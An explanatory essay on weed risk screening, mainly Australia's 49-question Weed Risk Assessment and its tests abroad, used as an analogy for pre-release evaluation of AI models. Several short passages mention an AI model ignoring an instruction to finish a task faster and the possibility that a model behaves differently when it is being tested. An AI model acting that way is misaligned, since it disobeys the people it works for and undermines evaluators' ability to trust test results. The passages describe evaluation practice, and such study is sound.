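# What weed and pest risk screening teaches about predicting harm from AI deployment

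## How weed screening works and what it shares with AI evaluation

Weed risk assessment means estimating, before a plant enters a country, how likely it is to become a weed there. Border agencies have relied on it since the 1990s, and similar schemes exist for animals. An assessor scores the plant on its biology and its record in other countries, and the plant is kept out if its total passes a threshold.

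AI companies face a similar decision. Before they release a model, they test what it can do and how it behaves, and the results help them decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Both decisions rely on traits measured beforehand, but any harm depends on where the plant or model later ends up, how much of it there is, and what people do with it. Weed screening has the longer record, and ecologists in many countries have compared its scores with what the plants later did.

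### The stages between arrival and harm

A plant passes through several stages before it does much damage. It is introduced when people bring it to a region, on purpose or by accident. It is established, or "naturalised" in much of the botanical literature, once it forms a self-sustaining wild population. It is invasive if it then spreads widely. Some authors call a plant invasive only if it also causes harm, so two studies can use the same term and count different plants.

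Few introduced plants become weeds, and those that do may take a long time. In *A proposed conservation weed risk assessment system for the New Zealand border*, Williams, Wilton and Spencer attributed the main deficiencies of existing border models to these two facts. They used data on 25,000 exotic plant species already in New Zealand to study how plants progress from being present in the country to being naturalised, and then to being conservation weeds. The chance of moving between stages varied greatly between groups of plants, so a single rate for all plants would mislead an assessor.

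The delay also makes screening systems harder to test, because a plant that looks harmless today may spread later. *Testing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment with different estimates for invasiveness* (Speek, Davies and colleagues, 2012) covers 111 exotic plants in the Netherlands and leaves out every species that naturalised after 1950, because those plants might not yet have reached all the sites that suit them.

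Harm itself has several parts. Speek and colleagues use a formula for a plant's overall impact:

I = R × A × E

Here R is the size of the plant's range, A is its average abundance within that range, and E is the effect of each individual plant. Common ragweed's allergenic pollen is an example of E. Because the factors multiply, a plant that is close to zero on any one of them does little damage. A screen can therefore be good at predicting how far a plant will spread but poor at predicting how much harm it will do.

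Whether a plant establishes depends on both its biology and propagule pressure, meaning how many individuals people release and how often. An assessor at the border can rarely know the propagule pressure in advance.

### From a prohibited list to a permitted list

Before 1996, Australian officials checked each proposed plant import against a prohibited list they kept under the Quarantine Act 1908. The list covered plants that were known weeds elsewhere or whose import carried a known risk of pests and diseases. A plant that wasn't on the list could be imported.

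After several incursions of exotic pests and diseases, the Australian government had the Nairn committee review its quarantine system in 1996. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system*, the committee concluded that the prohibited list did too little to keep out new weeds. It found that ornamental plants for the nursery trade particularly needed stronger assessment, and it recommended that Australia regulate seed imports through a permitted list.

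In April 1997 the government adopted the Weed Risk Assessment (WRA), a scoring system of 49 questions, for all new plants. The Quarantine Proclamation 1998 then barred entry to every plant species not on the Permitted Seeds List, and a new species could be added to the list only after an assessment found it had a low potential to become a weed. A new Biosecurity Act replaced the old legislation in June 2016 but did not change the assessment process.

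After the switch from a prohibited list to a permitted list, a plant that nobody had studied no longer got in by default but stayed out until somebody assessed it. Australia made one large exception, keeping species on the permitted list if they were already in the country and not under an official programme of eradication or containment, because its international obligations required this. In a review that ended in December 2006, the department replaced 2,913 listings of whole genera with the species from those genera that were already present. A place on the permitted list can therefore mean either that a plant passed its assessment or that it arrived before assessments began.

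The scoring system is older than the policy. Paul Pheloung developed it at the Western Australian Department of Agriculture, and *Hawaii-Pacific Weed Risk Assessment* (Chimera, 2019) dates its first testing in Australia to 1994. New Zealand tested a modified version in 1995, and Hawaii did so in 1998.

### The 49 questions and the thresholds

The questions fall into eight groups, and the Department of Agriculture's *Form A* gives assessors guidance on each one. Three questions concern domestication. A plant counts as highly domesticated only if humans have substantially selected it for at least 20 generations, on the reasoning that breeders tend to remove noxious characteristics. Five more questions cover climate and distribution, including how well the plant suits Australian climates and how good the data are for judging that.

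Another five cover the plant's record elsewhere: whether it has naturalised outside its native range, whether it is a weed of gardens, of farms and forestry or of natural ecosystems, and whether a close relative with similar biology is a weed. The largest group has 12 questions on undesirable traits such as thorns, toxicity and a habit of forming dense thickets. Four questions on plant type cover whether the plant is aquatic, a grass, a woody plant that fixes nitrogen, or a plant with bulbs or tubers. The remaining 20 cover reproduction (seven), dispersal (eight) and persistence (five). The persistence questions include whether seeds survive in the soil for more than a year.

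Most answers add or subtract a single point. Being aquatic adds five, because water plants can clog rivers and lakes and deprive them of light and oxygen. Some answers also change the value of others. A good climate match multiplies the points for weediness elsewhere, since a weed of cold grasslands is less of a worry in the tropics. A plant loses points if people have repeatedly introduced it outside its home range and it has never naturalised there. Speek and colleagues give the range of possible totals as −26 to +60.

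The total leads to one of three recommendations, which the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* sets out as follows:

- 0 or less: accept the plant for import.
- 1 to 6: keep the plant out, pending further evaluation.
- Above 6: reject the plant.

Papers differ slightly in their score cutoffs. Some reject a plant at a score of 6, and Speek and colleagues place a score of exactly 0 in the middle band. Comparing accuracy figures from two studies therefore requires checking which cutoffs each one used.

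Pheloung and his colleagues set the thresholds by running the system on 370 species, from serious weeds to useful crops. They wanted it to reject weeds, accept harmless plants and leave few cases undecided. These aims conflict. Lowering the score needed for rejection catches more weeds but also rejects more harmless plants, while a wide band of scores between acceptance and rejection avoids both errors but leaves more cases undecided.

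Riddle, Porritt and Reading describe a three-tiered process in *Australia's Weed Risk Assessment system and the Permitted Seeds List*. Officials first establish whether the plant is already in Australia, and if it is not, they score it. If the plant scores in the middle band, between 1 and 6, the importer can supply more information and have the plant scored again, or go on to the third tier, which the Department of Agriculture's *The Weed Risk Assessment (WRA) process* calls post-entry evaluation.

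Other regions have kept the structure and replaced the local details. The University of Florida's *Australia/New Zealand Weed Risk Assessment adapted for Florida* replaces Australian climates with Florida's climate zones. For the Netherlands, Speek and colleagues swapped a question about regions with long dry periods for one about regions with frost.

### One plant, scored

The sabiá is a thorny tree from the dry north-east of Brazil, where people plant it for stakes, firewood and fodder. In *Mimosa caesalpiniifolia*, Chimera (2017) scored the tree with the Hawaii-Pacific version of the WRA. Eight of the 49 questions show how the points add up.

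| Question | Australian guidance | Answer for the sabiá | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised beyond its native range? | Regional floras record it growing wild clearly outside that range | Yes, in Africa | +2 |
| Weedy relative in the same genus? | The relative must have similar biology | Yes; *Mimosa pigra* infests tropical wetlands | +2 |
| Thorns, spines or burrs? | They cause pain or discomfort to animals or people | Yes | +1 |
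| Woody plant that fixes nitrogen? | Many woody legumes are weeds, above all in conservation areas | Yes | +1 |
| Unpalatable to grazing animals? | Consider whether local herbivores could control it | No; goats and sheep eat it all year | −1 |
| Time from germination to viable seed | One year +1; two or three years 0; four or more −1 | Two years | 0 |
| Do birds disperse it? | Seeds must grow after a bird has eaten and passed them | No | −1 |
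| Forms dense thickets? | Thickets block passage or exclude other species | Left blank | 0 |

The first two answers would normally earn one point each. They earn two here because Chimera rated both the climate match and the quality of the climate data as high. The eight answers come to 4 and the other 41 questions add 3, for a total of 7. A score of 7 is rated "High Risk" in Hawaii and leads to rejection in Australia.

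The margin is narrow. One of the points comes from shade tolerance, on which the evidence is mixed. A plant database lists the tree as needing a sunny position, but an experiment with shade cloth in Brazil found that young plants grew best under 50% shade. Chimera relied on the experiment. If he had left the question blank, the score would have been 6, which is in the middle band. He did leave the question on garden weeds blank. A global compendium of weeds lists the sabiá without specifying what kind of weed it is. Under the Australian guidance, assessors should answer yes in that situation, which would have raised the score further above the line.

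Chimera left 13 questions blank, which the rules permit. Speek and colleagues answered as few as 17 of the 49 for some of their Dutch plants. The department requires a minimum number of answers, but it considers the tolerance for gaps a strength because it believes this improves prediction for rare and little-known species. The tolerance does make it possible to score such species, but the scores may not be accurate, because the effect of a blank varies by question. For thorns or toxicity, a "no" and a blank both give 0, so a plant that nobody has examined looks as safe as one that botanists have found harmless. For most questions on dispersal, a "no" subtracts a point, so a blank makes the plant look slightly riskier than a "no" would. On climate, the guidance is openly precautionary and requires an assessor who has no computer analysis to assume the best possible match.

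A high score is also not a prediction of disaster. In *Coffea arabica*, Chimera (2019) gave arabica coffee a 9, again "High Risk", after answering "no" to whether the species is highly domesticated. A "yes" would have subtracted three points, though the answers to two follow-up questions could have changed that deduction.

### Measuring whether a screen works

Researchers test how well a screen performs by comparing its verdicts with outcomes. Suppose officials screen 200 plants, let them all in whatever the verdict, and wait to see which ones do harm. The numbers below are invented.

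| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Cleared by the screen | 4 | 112 | 116 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all candidates that turn out to be harmful, whatever their test results. Here it is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful plants that the screen flags: 36 out of 40, or 90%. The four harmful plants that it cleared are false negatives. Specificity is the share of harmless plants that the screen clears, which is 112 out of 160, or 70%. The 48 harmless plants that it flagged are false positives. (The two percentages match the averages that the Department of Agriculture quotes for the WRA.)

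An official assessing a flagged plant needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged plants that are in fact harmful. Here it is 36 out of 84, or 43%, even though the screen caught nine in ten harmful plants. This value depends on the base rate as well as on the screen, and it falls as harmful plants become rarer.

All of these numbers except the base rate change when someone moves the threshold. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is calculated from the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful plant scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful plants score 12, 8 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 1 and −2. There are nine ways to pair a harmful plant with a harmless one, and the harmful plant scores higher in every pair except 4 and 6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

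If officials reject every plant that scores above 6, they catch two of the three harmful plants and reject no harmless ones. If they reject every plant that scores above 3, they catch all three harmful plants but also reject one harmless one. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is 0.89 in both cases. To calculate it, researchers plot the share of harmful plants flagged against the share of harmless plants flagged at every possible threshold, and measure the area beneath the line. Speek and colleagues explain that 0.5 is no better than a random guess and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC can be high even when an agency has chosen a bad threshold, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the agency's actual rule will make.

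The WRA fits this scheme imperfectly because it has three outcomes. Researchers have to decide whether to count a plant in the middle band as flagged, cleared or neither, and their choice changes the accuracy figures.

A more basic obstacle is that a working border system rejects some plants, whereas officials in the invented example let every plant in. Once an agency rejects a plant, nobody can observe how it would have behaved in the country, so nobody can say whether it belongs with the 36 or with the 48. This gap in the evidence, called selective verification, is why most tests of the WRA use plants that entered a country long before anyone screened them.

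### Testing AI models before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities or behaviour to help decide whether to release it. Capability tests are meant to find the upper limit of what a model can do. A tester might give the model computer security exercises and count how many systems it breaks into, or set it laboratory problems that normally take a specialist to solve. A careful tester supplies good tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, because a poor result is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to draw out the model's best performance.

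Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The tester sets up a situation, such as an office task that the model could finish faster by ignoring an instruction, and counts how often the model ignores the instruction over many runs. The result is a rate for the tested situations, but users will bring others. Only a comparison after release can establish whether the rate holds in production traffic, the developers' term for users' real conversations and tasks.

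Each part of weed screening has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation, though a plant, unlike a model, cannot behave differently because it is being tested. A trait corresponds to an individual test result. The WRA uses evidence of capability, such as whether a plant produces viable seed, and evidence closer to a record of conduct, such as the plant's history as a weed in other countries. Its question about weedy relatives corresponds to asking how a new model's predecessors behaved. The score corresponds to whatever method combines the test results into an overall risk rating. In the WRA this is a fixed sum that any reader can recompute, as with the sabiá. AI developers more often weigh their results by judgement, which leaves an outsider much less to check.

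The threshold corresponds to the level of risk at which a developer has committed to hold a model back or add safeguards. Release corresponds to letting a plant through the border. Like planting, it can be gradual, and a trial with a few selected customers resembles post-entry evaluation. Harm corresponds to the damage that follows once the model is in use, and quantity matters as much as it does for plants. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every million, a tester who runs a thousand conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a service with ten million daily conversations will produce about ten cases each day.

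## Tests on species whose outcome was already known

To avoid selective verification, researchers test the WRA on plants that arrived long ago. They score each one as if an importer had just proposed it, which takes about a day of reading. But the scorers usually already know whether the plant became a weed.

### The founding test

Later tests followed the pattern of Pheloung's own, from the mid-1990s. Six scientists scored plants they knew, from useful species that had never caused trouble to serious weeds. The project also scored every plant that Australia had declared noxious, using a reference book on those weeds. Assessors had to treat each plant as if it had not yet arrived, so a serious Australian weed could earn points for its record in other countries but not in Australia.

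The outcomes came from a survey of 12 scientists, who rated the plants they knew as 0 for a non-weed, 1 for a minor weed or 2 for a serious weed. Each of the 370 species in the final comparison had ratings from at least two scientists. Their combined opinion was that 139 species were serious weeds, 147 were minor weeds and 84 were not weeds.

The WRA accepted none of the serious weeds, but it accepted 16% of the minor weeds (about 24 plants). It rejected 7% of the non-weeds (about six) and left 29% of all the species for further evaluation.

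The results for serious weeds and non-weeds are weaker than they look, because both count plants in the middle band, which are sent for further evaluation, as successes. Officials have neither admitted a serious weed nor rejected a harmless plant at that point, so a screen that sent every plant for further evaluation would score perfectly on both.

The scores of serious weeds and non-weeds overlapped, so no threshold could separate them completely. Accepting only plants that scored 0 or less kept out every serious weed. Pheloung compared two options for the rejection threshold.

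| Reject a plant that scores | Non-weeds rejected | Species left for further evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 7% (about 6 of 84) | 29% (about 107 of 370) |
| 6 or more | 15% (about 13 of 84) | 22% (about 81 of 370) |

Lowering the threshold by one point would have spared officials about 26 further evaluations but rejected about seven more harmless plants. Some of those plants were useful, and Pheloung kept the higher threshold.

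Even so, the WRA rejected 26% of the species that the surveyed scientists considered useful. Some of these were also weeds, so rejecting them was not always a mistake. Peter Williams, who wrote the 1999 journal paper on the system with Pheloung and Halloy, thought that an agency would need other procedures alongside the score, including a cost-benefit analysis. The WRA measures only the risk of weediness, and a plant's benefits can outweigh that risk.

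Pheloung also ran two older, simpler systems on the same species. Hazard's system, from 1988, accepted 1% of the serious weeds, rejected 11% of the non-weeds and left 39% of all species undecided. Panetta's, from 1993, accepted no serious weeds and left only 20% of species undecided, but it rejected 26% of the non-weeds. The WRA did best overall, though its lead over Hazard's system was modest. Pheloung had adjusted the WRA to these same species, which gave it an advantage.

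### Why the founding test flatters the system

Pheloung reported the WRA's accuracy on the same 370 species he had used to tune it. Any system with adjustable points and thresholds will fit its tuning data better than new data, because some of the adjustments match chance patterns in the sample, a problem called overfitting. The usual remedy is to tune the system on some of the species and report only how it performs on the rest. The same problem arises when an AI developer builds a risk score around past models and then reports how well it sorts those models.

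The assessors' knowledge is harder to correct for. An expert who has spent years fighting a weed cannot easily set that experience aside when deciding whether it "forms dense thickets". The reference book adds another bias. Toxicity, thorns and long-lived seeds were all worth recording in a book about noxious weeds, but harmless plants rarely get such attention, so assessors may miss the same traits in them.

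Assessors also had the benefit of hindsight in the evidence they used. For a plant that reached Australia in 1900, they could use whatever botanists elsewhere had learned about it by the 1990s, while an official deciding in 1900 would have had far less evidence. A stricter test would use only sources that existed when the plant arrived, but this would leave many of the 49 questions blank.

The labels are uncertain too, since they are based on scientists' opinions rather than measured spread or damage. Williams reported that respondents' weediness scores varied a great deal, largely according to how useful they thought the plant was. A farm scientist and a conservationist could give the same pasture grass different labels. Some of the WRA's apparent errors and successes may therefore reflect disagreements about what counts as a weed. Speek and colleagues' Dutch test, which the next section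 covers, used measured spread instead.

### Tests in other countries

Later tests avoid the tuning problem because researchers in other countries applied the Australian points and thresholds, with small local changes, to plants that had not been used to set them.

*Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) scored 158 species from 52 plant families. The WRA rejected 92% of the species known to be invasive in the state. It accepted 73% of the non-invaders, rejected 8% and left 19% undecided. It was equally accurate for invaders of farmland and of natural areas. In Hawaii, the version of the WRA that Daehler and colleagues published in 2004 missed about 5% of the major pests.

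In *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) then averaged the results of six tests: New Zealand, Hawaii, Hawaii with other Pacific islands, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida. On average, the WRA correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders.

The six-region average of 70% counts a non-invader as correct only if the WRA accepted it, whereas Pheloung's 93% also includes non-weeds the WRA left undecided. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the system got worse outside Australia. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on thresholds. For identifying major weeds, it was 0.86 in the Australian data and reached 0.99 in the Czech Republic, so tuning on the 370 species doesn't seem to have been the main reason the WRA could rank plants.

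Gordon and colleagues concluded that a new region could adopt the WRA as an initial screen without testing it again. A team working with the Canadian Food Inspection Agency decided to test it first, partly because Canada's winters are harsher than those of any region in the earlier tests. The team chose 152 species that had been in Canada for at least 50 years, and a panel of 14 experts classed them as major weeds, minor weeds or non-weeds. Assessors excluded all evidence from Canada, but most of them knew the country's weeds, so they could not score the species blind. The standard thresholds gave these results.

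| Experts' verdict | Accepted | Further evaluation | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major weed (50) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Minor weed (50) | 2 | 5 | 43 |
| Non-weed (52) | 7 | 23 | 22 |

The WRA caught every major weed, but it also rejected 22 of the 52 harmless plants and accepted only seven. A follow-up screen for the undecided cases raised the number of harmless plants rejected to 23 (44%), including the snowdrop, the dog rose and the European ash.

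The Canadian team traced part of the problem to how the WRA adds up points. Ten of the 23 plants could not be expected to survive winter in large parts of Canada. They scored low on climate, but points for undesirable traits and weediness elsewhere still put them over the threshold. The team proposed multiplying the likelihood of establishment by the severity of the consequences instead. A plant that would die in its first winter would then score close to zero, even if it was thorny or toxic.

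Another part of the explanation is which plants a test counts as harmless. Of the 52 Canadian non-weeds, the WRA rejected three of the 19 that had never naturalised (16%) and 20 of the 33 that had formed wild populations without becoming weeds (61%). It was much better at recognising plants that would fail to establish than those that would establish and do no harm.

Rejection rates for harmless plants vary widely across the published tests, as do the definitions used to calculate them. In this table, a "casual" plant is one that occasionally grows wild but does not sustain a population.

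| Test | Plants treated as harmless | Share rejected | AUC, counting minor weeds as weeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Woody species that were casual or never naturalised | 2% | 0.95 |
| Australia | Non-weeds, by survey | 7% | – |
| Florida | Non-invaders | 8% | – |
| Bonin Islands | Non-pests | 23% | – |
| Canada | Non-weeds, by expert panel | 44% | 0.87 |
| Spain | Casual species | 50% | 0.79 |

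Definitions cannot explain all the variation in results, because the Czech and Spanish tests both used casual species and their results are at opposite ends of the table. The Spanish result, from the only Mediterranean test here, suggests that the system really does work less well in some places.

In *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues (2010) looked for other causes of variation. They found that the tests differed in the proportion of weeds among the test species and in how much evidence an assessor needed before answering a question. Such differences had little effect on overall accuracy in the Florida data. They still recommended more consistent rules, so that a reader who sees 8% in one test and 44% in another can tell whether the screen or the test design made the difference.

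### Resolving the undecided cases

If more than a quarter of cases remain open after screening, the agency saves less work than it hoped. In Hawaii, Daehler and his colleagues added a secondary screen for these cases only, the plants in the middle band. The assessor works through a short decision tree built from a few of the original questions, such as whether a tree tolerates shade or whether birds spread its seeds, and can then accept or reject most of the plants.

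*Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, a conference talk (Gordon 2008), credits the secondary screen with cutting the share of undecided species from 27% to 10%. The Canadian test gives an idea of the errors the screen can make in doing so. Of the 23 non-weeds it received there, the screen accepted 18, rejected one and left four undecided. It also accepted all five of the minor weeds it received.

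Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage a minor weed does. The screen cleared 18 harmless plants, sparing importers the cost of field trials, and it let no major weeds through, because the main score had already rejected them all. But it also let in the five minor weeds, which had been undecided cases until then. An agency that reports only the fall in undecided cases leaves out those five weeds.

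### The best threshold differs between regions

The Canadian team also asked whether a different threshold would have worked better. They used Youden's index, the share of weeds that a screen rejects minus the share of non-weeds it rejects. A perfect screen scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.

At the standard threshold, the WRA rejected 93 of the 100 Canadian weeds and 22 of the 52 non-weeds, which gives an index of 0.93 − 0.42, or 0.51. The index peaked at 0.64 with a threshold of 10. If only major weeds count as weeds, the index is 0.36 at the standard threshold and peaks at 0.55 with a threshold of 14. Nishida and colleagues found in 2009 that a threshold of 10 worked best for Japan.

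Part of this shift comes from the choice of target, since a threshold of 14 suits a regulator who wants to stop major weeds but will accept minor ones, while 10 suits a regulator who wants to stop both. The rest seems to come from Canadian plants scoring higher in every category than plants in other tests. Even those that had never naturalised averaged about 3 points. The team had followed the international guidance closely and could not explain the higher scores.

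Raising the threshold would also admit more harmful species, as the Canadian team said. Youden's index doesn't fully reflect this drawback because it gives equal weight to the share of weeds let in and the share of harmless plants turned away. If missing one weed does as much harm as rejecting 50 garden plants, an agency should accept a lower index to catch more weeds. The team had also picked the best thresholds using the same 152 species, which is the overfitting problem again, and they recommended that future work use separate sets of species for tuning and testing.

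These results suggest that a screen's ranking carries over to new regions better than its threshold does. An agency can borrow the 49 questions and expect weeds to score higher than other plants. If it also borrows the threshold of 6, it won't know the error rates until it has scored a good number of local plants with known outcomes. Similarly, a score that marked an AI model as dangerous on one set of tests may not indicate the same danger after the tests or the models change.

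Countries often borrow weed screening systems from one another. Pfadenhauer, Kesler and colleagues (2025), in *A global census of weed risk assessment standards*, searched for officially adopted systems in 240 countries and territories. They found 20 systems in use across 81 of them, and eight of the 20 served more than one country. Canada has since adopted the United States' system, which used the WRA as its template but separated the likelihood of spread from the severity of impact.

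### Crops that score like weeds

The sharpest dispute over retrospective tests is about farm crops. Energy companies want plants that grow fast, need little care and tolerate poor soil, and many of the worst weeds have the same traits. *Predicting Biofuel Invasiveness* (Smith, Tekiela and Barney, 2015) assessed 16 potential US energy crops with both the WRA and the newer US system.

The researchers added two comparison groups. The first was 10 invasive plants originally introduced for agriculture, such as kudzu and johnsongrass, which they expected to score high. The second was 14 established crops, such as maize and wheat, which they expected to score low. They scored the sterile and fertile forms of the energy grass giant Miscanthus separately, which brought the number of bioenergy assessments to 17.

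| Group | Assessments | Rejected by the WRA | Rated high risk by the US system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive plants of farm origin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Established crops | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Bioenergy plants | 17 | 16 | 13 |

Both systems flagged all the invasive plants. But the WRA also rejected alfalfa, barley, canola, flax, oats, potatoes, rice, rye and wheat. It accepted only maize, cotton and soybeans, and was undecided on tobacco and sugarcane. The US system rated alfalfa, barley, canola, rice and rye as high risk, and gave rye a higher score than kudzu. (One sentence in the paper gives the number of high-risk crops as four, but its species table and overall total both imply five.)

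Because nine of the 14 familiar crops failed the same test, Smith and colleagues learned much less from a bioenergy plant's rejection. Had they scored only the bioenergy plants, they would have concluded that farmers should not grow most of them. They argued instead that no agency should base its policy on these scores alone when a valuable new crop is at stake.

They offered two explanations for the high crop scores. Assessors score a whole species, and a crop species can include very different plants. Grain sorghum and the weed shattercane both belong to *Sorghum bicolor*, so evidence about shattercane's scattered, long-lived seeds raises the grain's score. Crops are also much better studied than most wild plants. Agronomists have documented crops' weedy escapes in detail, while the ecological effects of most invasive plants remain unmeasured, so assessors have more evidence of weediness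 for rice than for an obscure plant that may be worse.

Gordon, Flory and colleagues (2016) responded in *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*. They rejected the conclusion as not robust, questioned both the design of the comparison and its outcome, and wrote that the study "misrepresents the utility of WRA tools". The 26 signatories included Daehler, Panetta and Anthony Koop, who led the development of the US system, as well as Philip Hulme, who had been one of the method's critics. Barney, Smith and Tekiela (2017) replied in the same journal with *Weed Risk Assessments Can Be Useful, But Have Limitations*.

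These results are not surprising, because Pheloung's test had already rejected 26% of useful species and the WRA was not designed to weigh a plant's benefits. Calling all 14 crops harmless is also debatable, since some have weedy forms or escape from fields. If shattercane, a form of sorghum, counts as a weed, then a high score for sorghum is partly correct. The results also do not show that the WRA would fail on ornamental plants, which make up much of a border agency's work.

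Still, the criticism holds for the use that Smith and colleagues had in mind. A regulator cannot choose among new crops with a screen that rejects nearly every candidate bioenergy plant and most established crops. One of the few distinctions the scores did make was between two forms of giant Miscanthus: the WRA rejected the fertile form and left the sterile one for further evaluation. Scoring the particular variety a grower wants to plant can therefore reveal differences that a score for the whole species would hide, though many varieties have too little published research for this to work.

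### Screening kits for fish

In 2005, Copp and colleagues adapted the WRA's structure and questions for freshwater fish, creating the Fish Invasiveness Screening Kit (FISK). Its 2016 successor, the Aquatic Species Invasiveness Screening Kit (AS-ISK), also covers other aquatic animals and plants, and adds questions about how climate change would alter the risk.

These kits matter because assessors use them widely. *Invasive species risk assessment in practice*, by Canavan, Canavan and colleagues, analysed survey responses collected from 107 practitioners in 2020 and 2021. The practitioners named more than 46 tools, most often FISK and the US weed system.

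Users of FISK and AS-ISK generally calibrate the threshold between medium and high risk for each region, much as the Canadian team looked for its best threshold. They first label a set of species as invasive or non-invasive, usually from published databases. Assessors score those species for the region, and the analyst calculates the AUC to check that the scores separate the two groups. The analyst then picks the threshold with the highest Youden's index, and species above it count as high risk.

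Calibrating locally deals with the drift that appeared in Canada and Japan, but it brings back two weaknesses of Pheloung's test. If an analyst reports accuracy on the same species used to set the threshold, the figure will be too high. The labels and scores may also be based on the same evidence. A fish with a long record of invasions is likely to be listed as invasive in a database, and it also gets points in the kit for that record. A high AUC then partly measures agreement between two summaries of the same history. A fairer test would use fish that had no such history when assessors scored them.

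Some agencies prefer a probability of harm to a score. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, paired a rapid assessment with a Bayesian network, a model that combines the evidence into such a probability. *Comparing invasive species risk screening tools FISRAM, ERSS, and FISK/AS-ISK* is one side of a published argument over whether this approach or the FISK family serves regulators better. A probability is easier to check than a score. If a model gives each of 50 fish species a 20% chance of becoming invasive, about ten should become invasive, whereas a FISK score gives no such expected number until someone calibrates it.

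### From test species to new candidates

Retrospective tests can show how well a score ranks species whose outcomes are known, and the WRA has a good record in these tests. Published AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 when researchers counted minor weeds as weeds.

Weeds made up 77% of Pheloung's test species and 66% of Canada's, because researchers need plenty of weeds to measure sensitivity. Harmful plants are much rarer among the plants that importers propose, which lowers the positive predictive value of screening. Hulme (2012), in *Weed risk assessment*, listed realistic base rates among the improvements that screening needed, but doubted that such improvements would make it predict better than a plant's invasion history and climate match.

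The harmless plants differ as well. Most introduced plants never naturalise, but 33 of Canada's 52 non-weeds had. The WRA rejected 61% of those 33 and only 16% of the rest, so its error rate on harmless ordinary imports could be well below the 44% in the Canadian test. It could also be higher than the 2% in the Czech test. The screen's specificity depends on the kind of harmless plant that people submit.

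Gordon and her colleagues tested the WRA on plants closer to real candidates for import. They scored 100 species introduced to the United States since 1995, using only evidence from outside the continental United States. The WRA accepted more than 70% of them, left 20% for further evaluation and rejected fewer than 10%, whereas it had rejected about three-quarters of the species in the Canadian test. A screening law would therefore have blocked far fewer plants than importers might have feared from the retrospective tests.

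The exercise measured the WRA's rejection rate, not its accuracy. The plants had been in the country for at most 13 years, too short a time for most weeds to become noticeable. But all 100 had entered without such screening, so ecologists can follow the species the WRA would have rejected as well as those it would have accepted. Counting which species have spread since 2008 would compare the scores with outcomes that no assessor could have known.

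## Which questions carry the prediction

Some of the WRA's 49 questions are about a plant's traits, and others are about where it grows and how it has behaved there. An agency needs to know which answers predict whether a plant will become a weed, because a plant that is newly bred or has rarely been grown abroad has traits but no record in other countries.

In an early test, Pheloung split the score into three parts and compared each with the surveyed scientists' ratings of his 370 test species. The biogeography part, which covers climate and the plant's record elsewhere, correlated most closely with the ratings, at 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.50 for biology and ecology (reproduction, dispersal and persistence) and 0.44 for undesirable attributes such as thorns and toxicity.

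The full score had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so biogeography alone accounted for about 38% of the variation in the ratings and the full score for about 48%. The other questions added only ten percentage points, partly because they overlap with the biogeography questions. Biology and biogeography scores had a correlation of 0.46, as one would expect if plants that seed heavily and spread easily have often already become weeds somewhere.

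*Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (National Research Council, 2002) also concluded that a record of invasion outside the native range was the most reliable predictor. It found traits less reliable. In the 1960s and 1970s, Baker listed the traits of an "ideal weed", including early maturity, heavy seeding and broad tolerance of conditions. The report points out that many plants with these traits have never invaded anywhere, and that some invaders, such as wild watsonia in Australia, have none of the traits usually thought to cause invasion.

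The committee also described a 1999 test by Goodwin and colleagues on European plants in New Brunswick, Canada. A model based on life form, stem height and flowering period did no better than chance at predicting which plants were invasive. When the researchers added geographic range to the candidate variables, the final model used only range and did clearly better. A wide range suggests that a plant can cope with many conditions, but it also gives people more chances to pick the plant up and carry it abroad. *Remember your roots (if you're an invasive plant, that is)*, a research summary for land managers, recommends native range size for weed screening partly because it is easier to look up than physical traits.

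### Reputation in the score and in the label

Pheloung's outcomes were expert opinions, and experts may call a plant a weed because it is known as one elsewhere. That would make the questions about its record look more predictive than they are. Speek and colleagues checked the WRA against field measurements as well as opinion, using their 111 plants naturalised in the Netherlands.

They measured regional frequency as the share of the country's roughly 37,000 one-kilometre squares in which botanists had recorded the plant. For change in frequency, they compared the first half of the twentieth century with its last decade. Local dominance was how often the plant covered more than 10% of the ground in the plots where it grew. The fourth outcome, which relied on judgement, was whether the plant appeared on a list of the worst invaders in surrounding regions, as 19 plants did. To calculate comparable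 AUCs, the team also labelled the top 19 plants on each field measure as invaders.

| Outcome | AUC | Confidence interval | Question groups that helped predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a black list | 0.86 | 0.78–0.94 | Weediness elsewhere, undesirable traits |
| Regional frequency | 0.69 | 0.56–0.82 | Climate and distribution |
| Local dominance | 0.59 | 0.41–0.76 | Weediness elsewhere |
| Change in frequency | 0.54 | 0.39–0.68 | None |

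The score may be no better than a guess at predicting local dominance and change in frequency, because the interval for each includes 0.5. The difference between the black list and regional frequency was not statistically significant either.

The 20 questions on reproduction, dispersal and persistence were not in the final model for any of the four outcomes. The team had expected dispersal scores to correlate with regional frequency, but climate and distribution predicted it instead. The only useful predictor of change in frequency was how long the plant had been in the country, with recent arrivals increasing faster.

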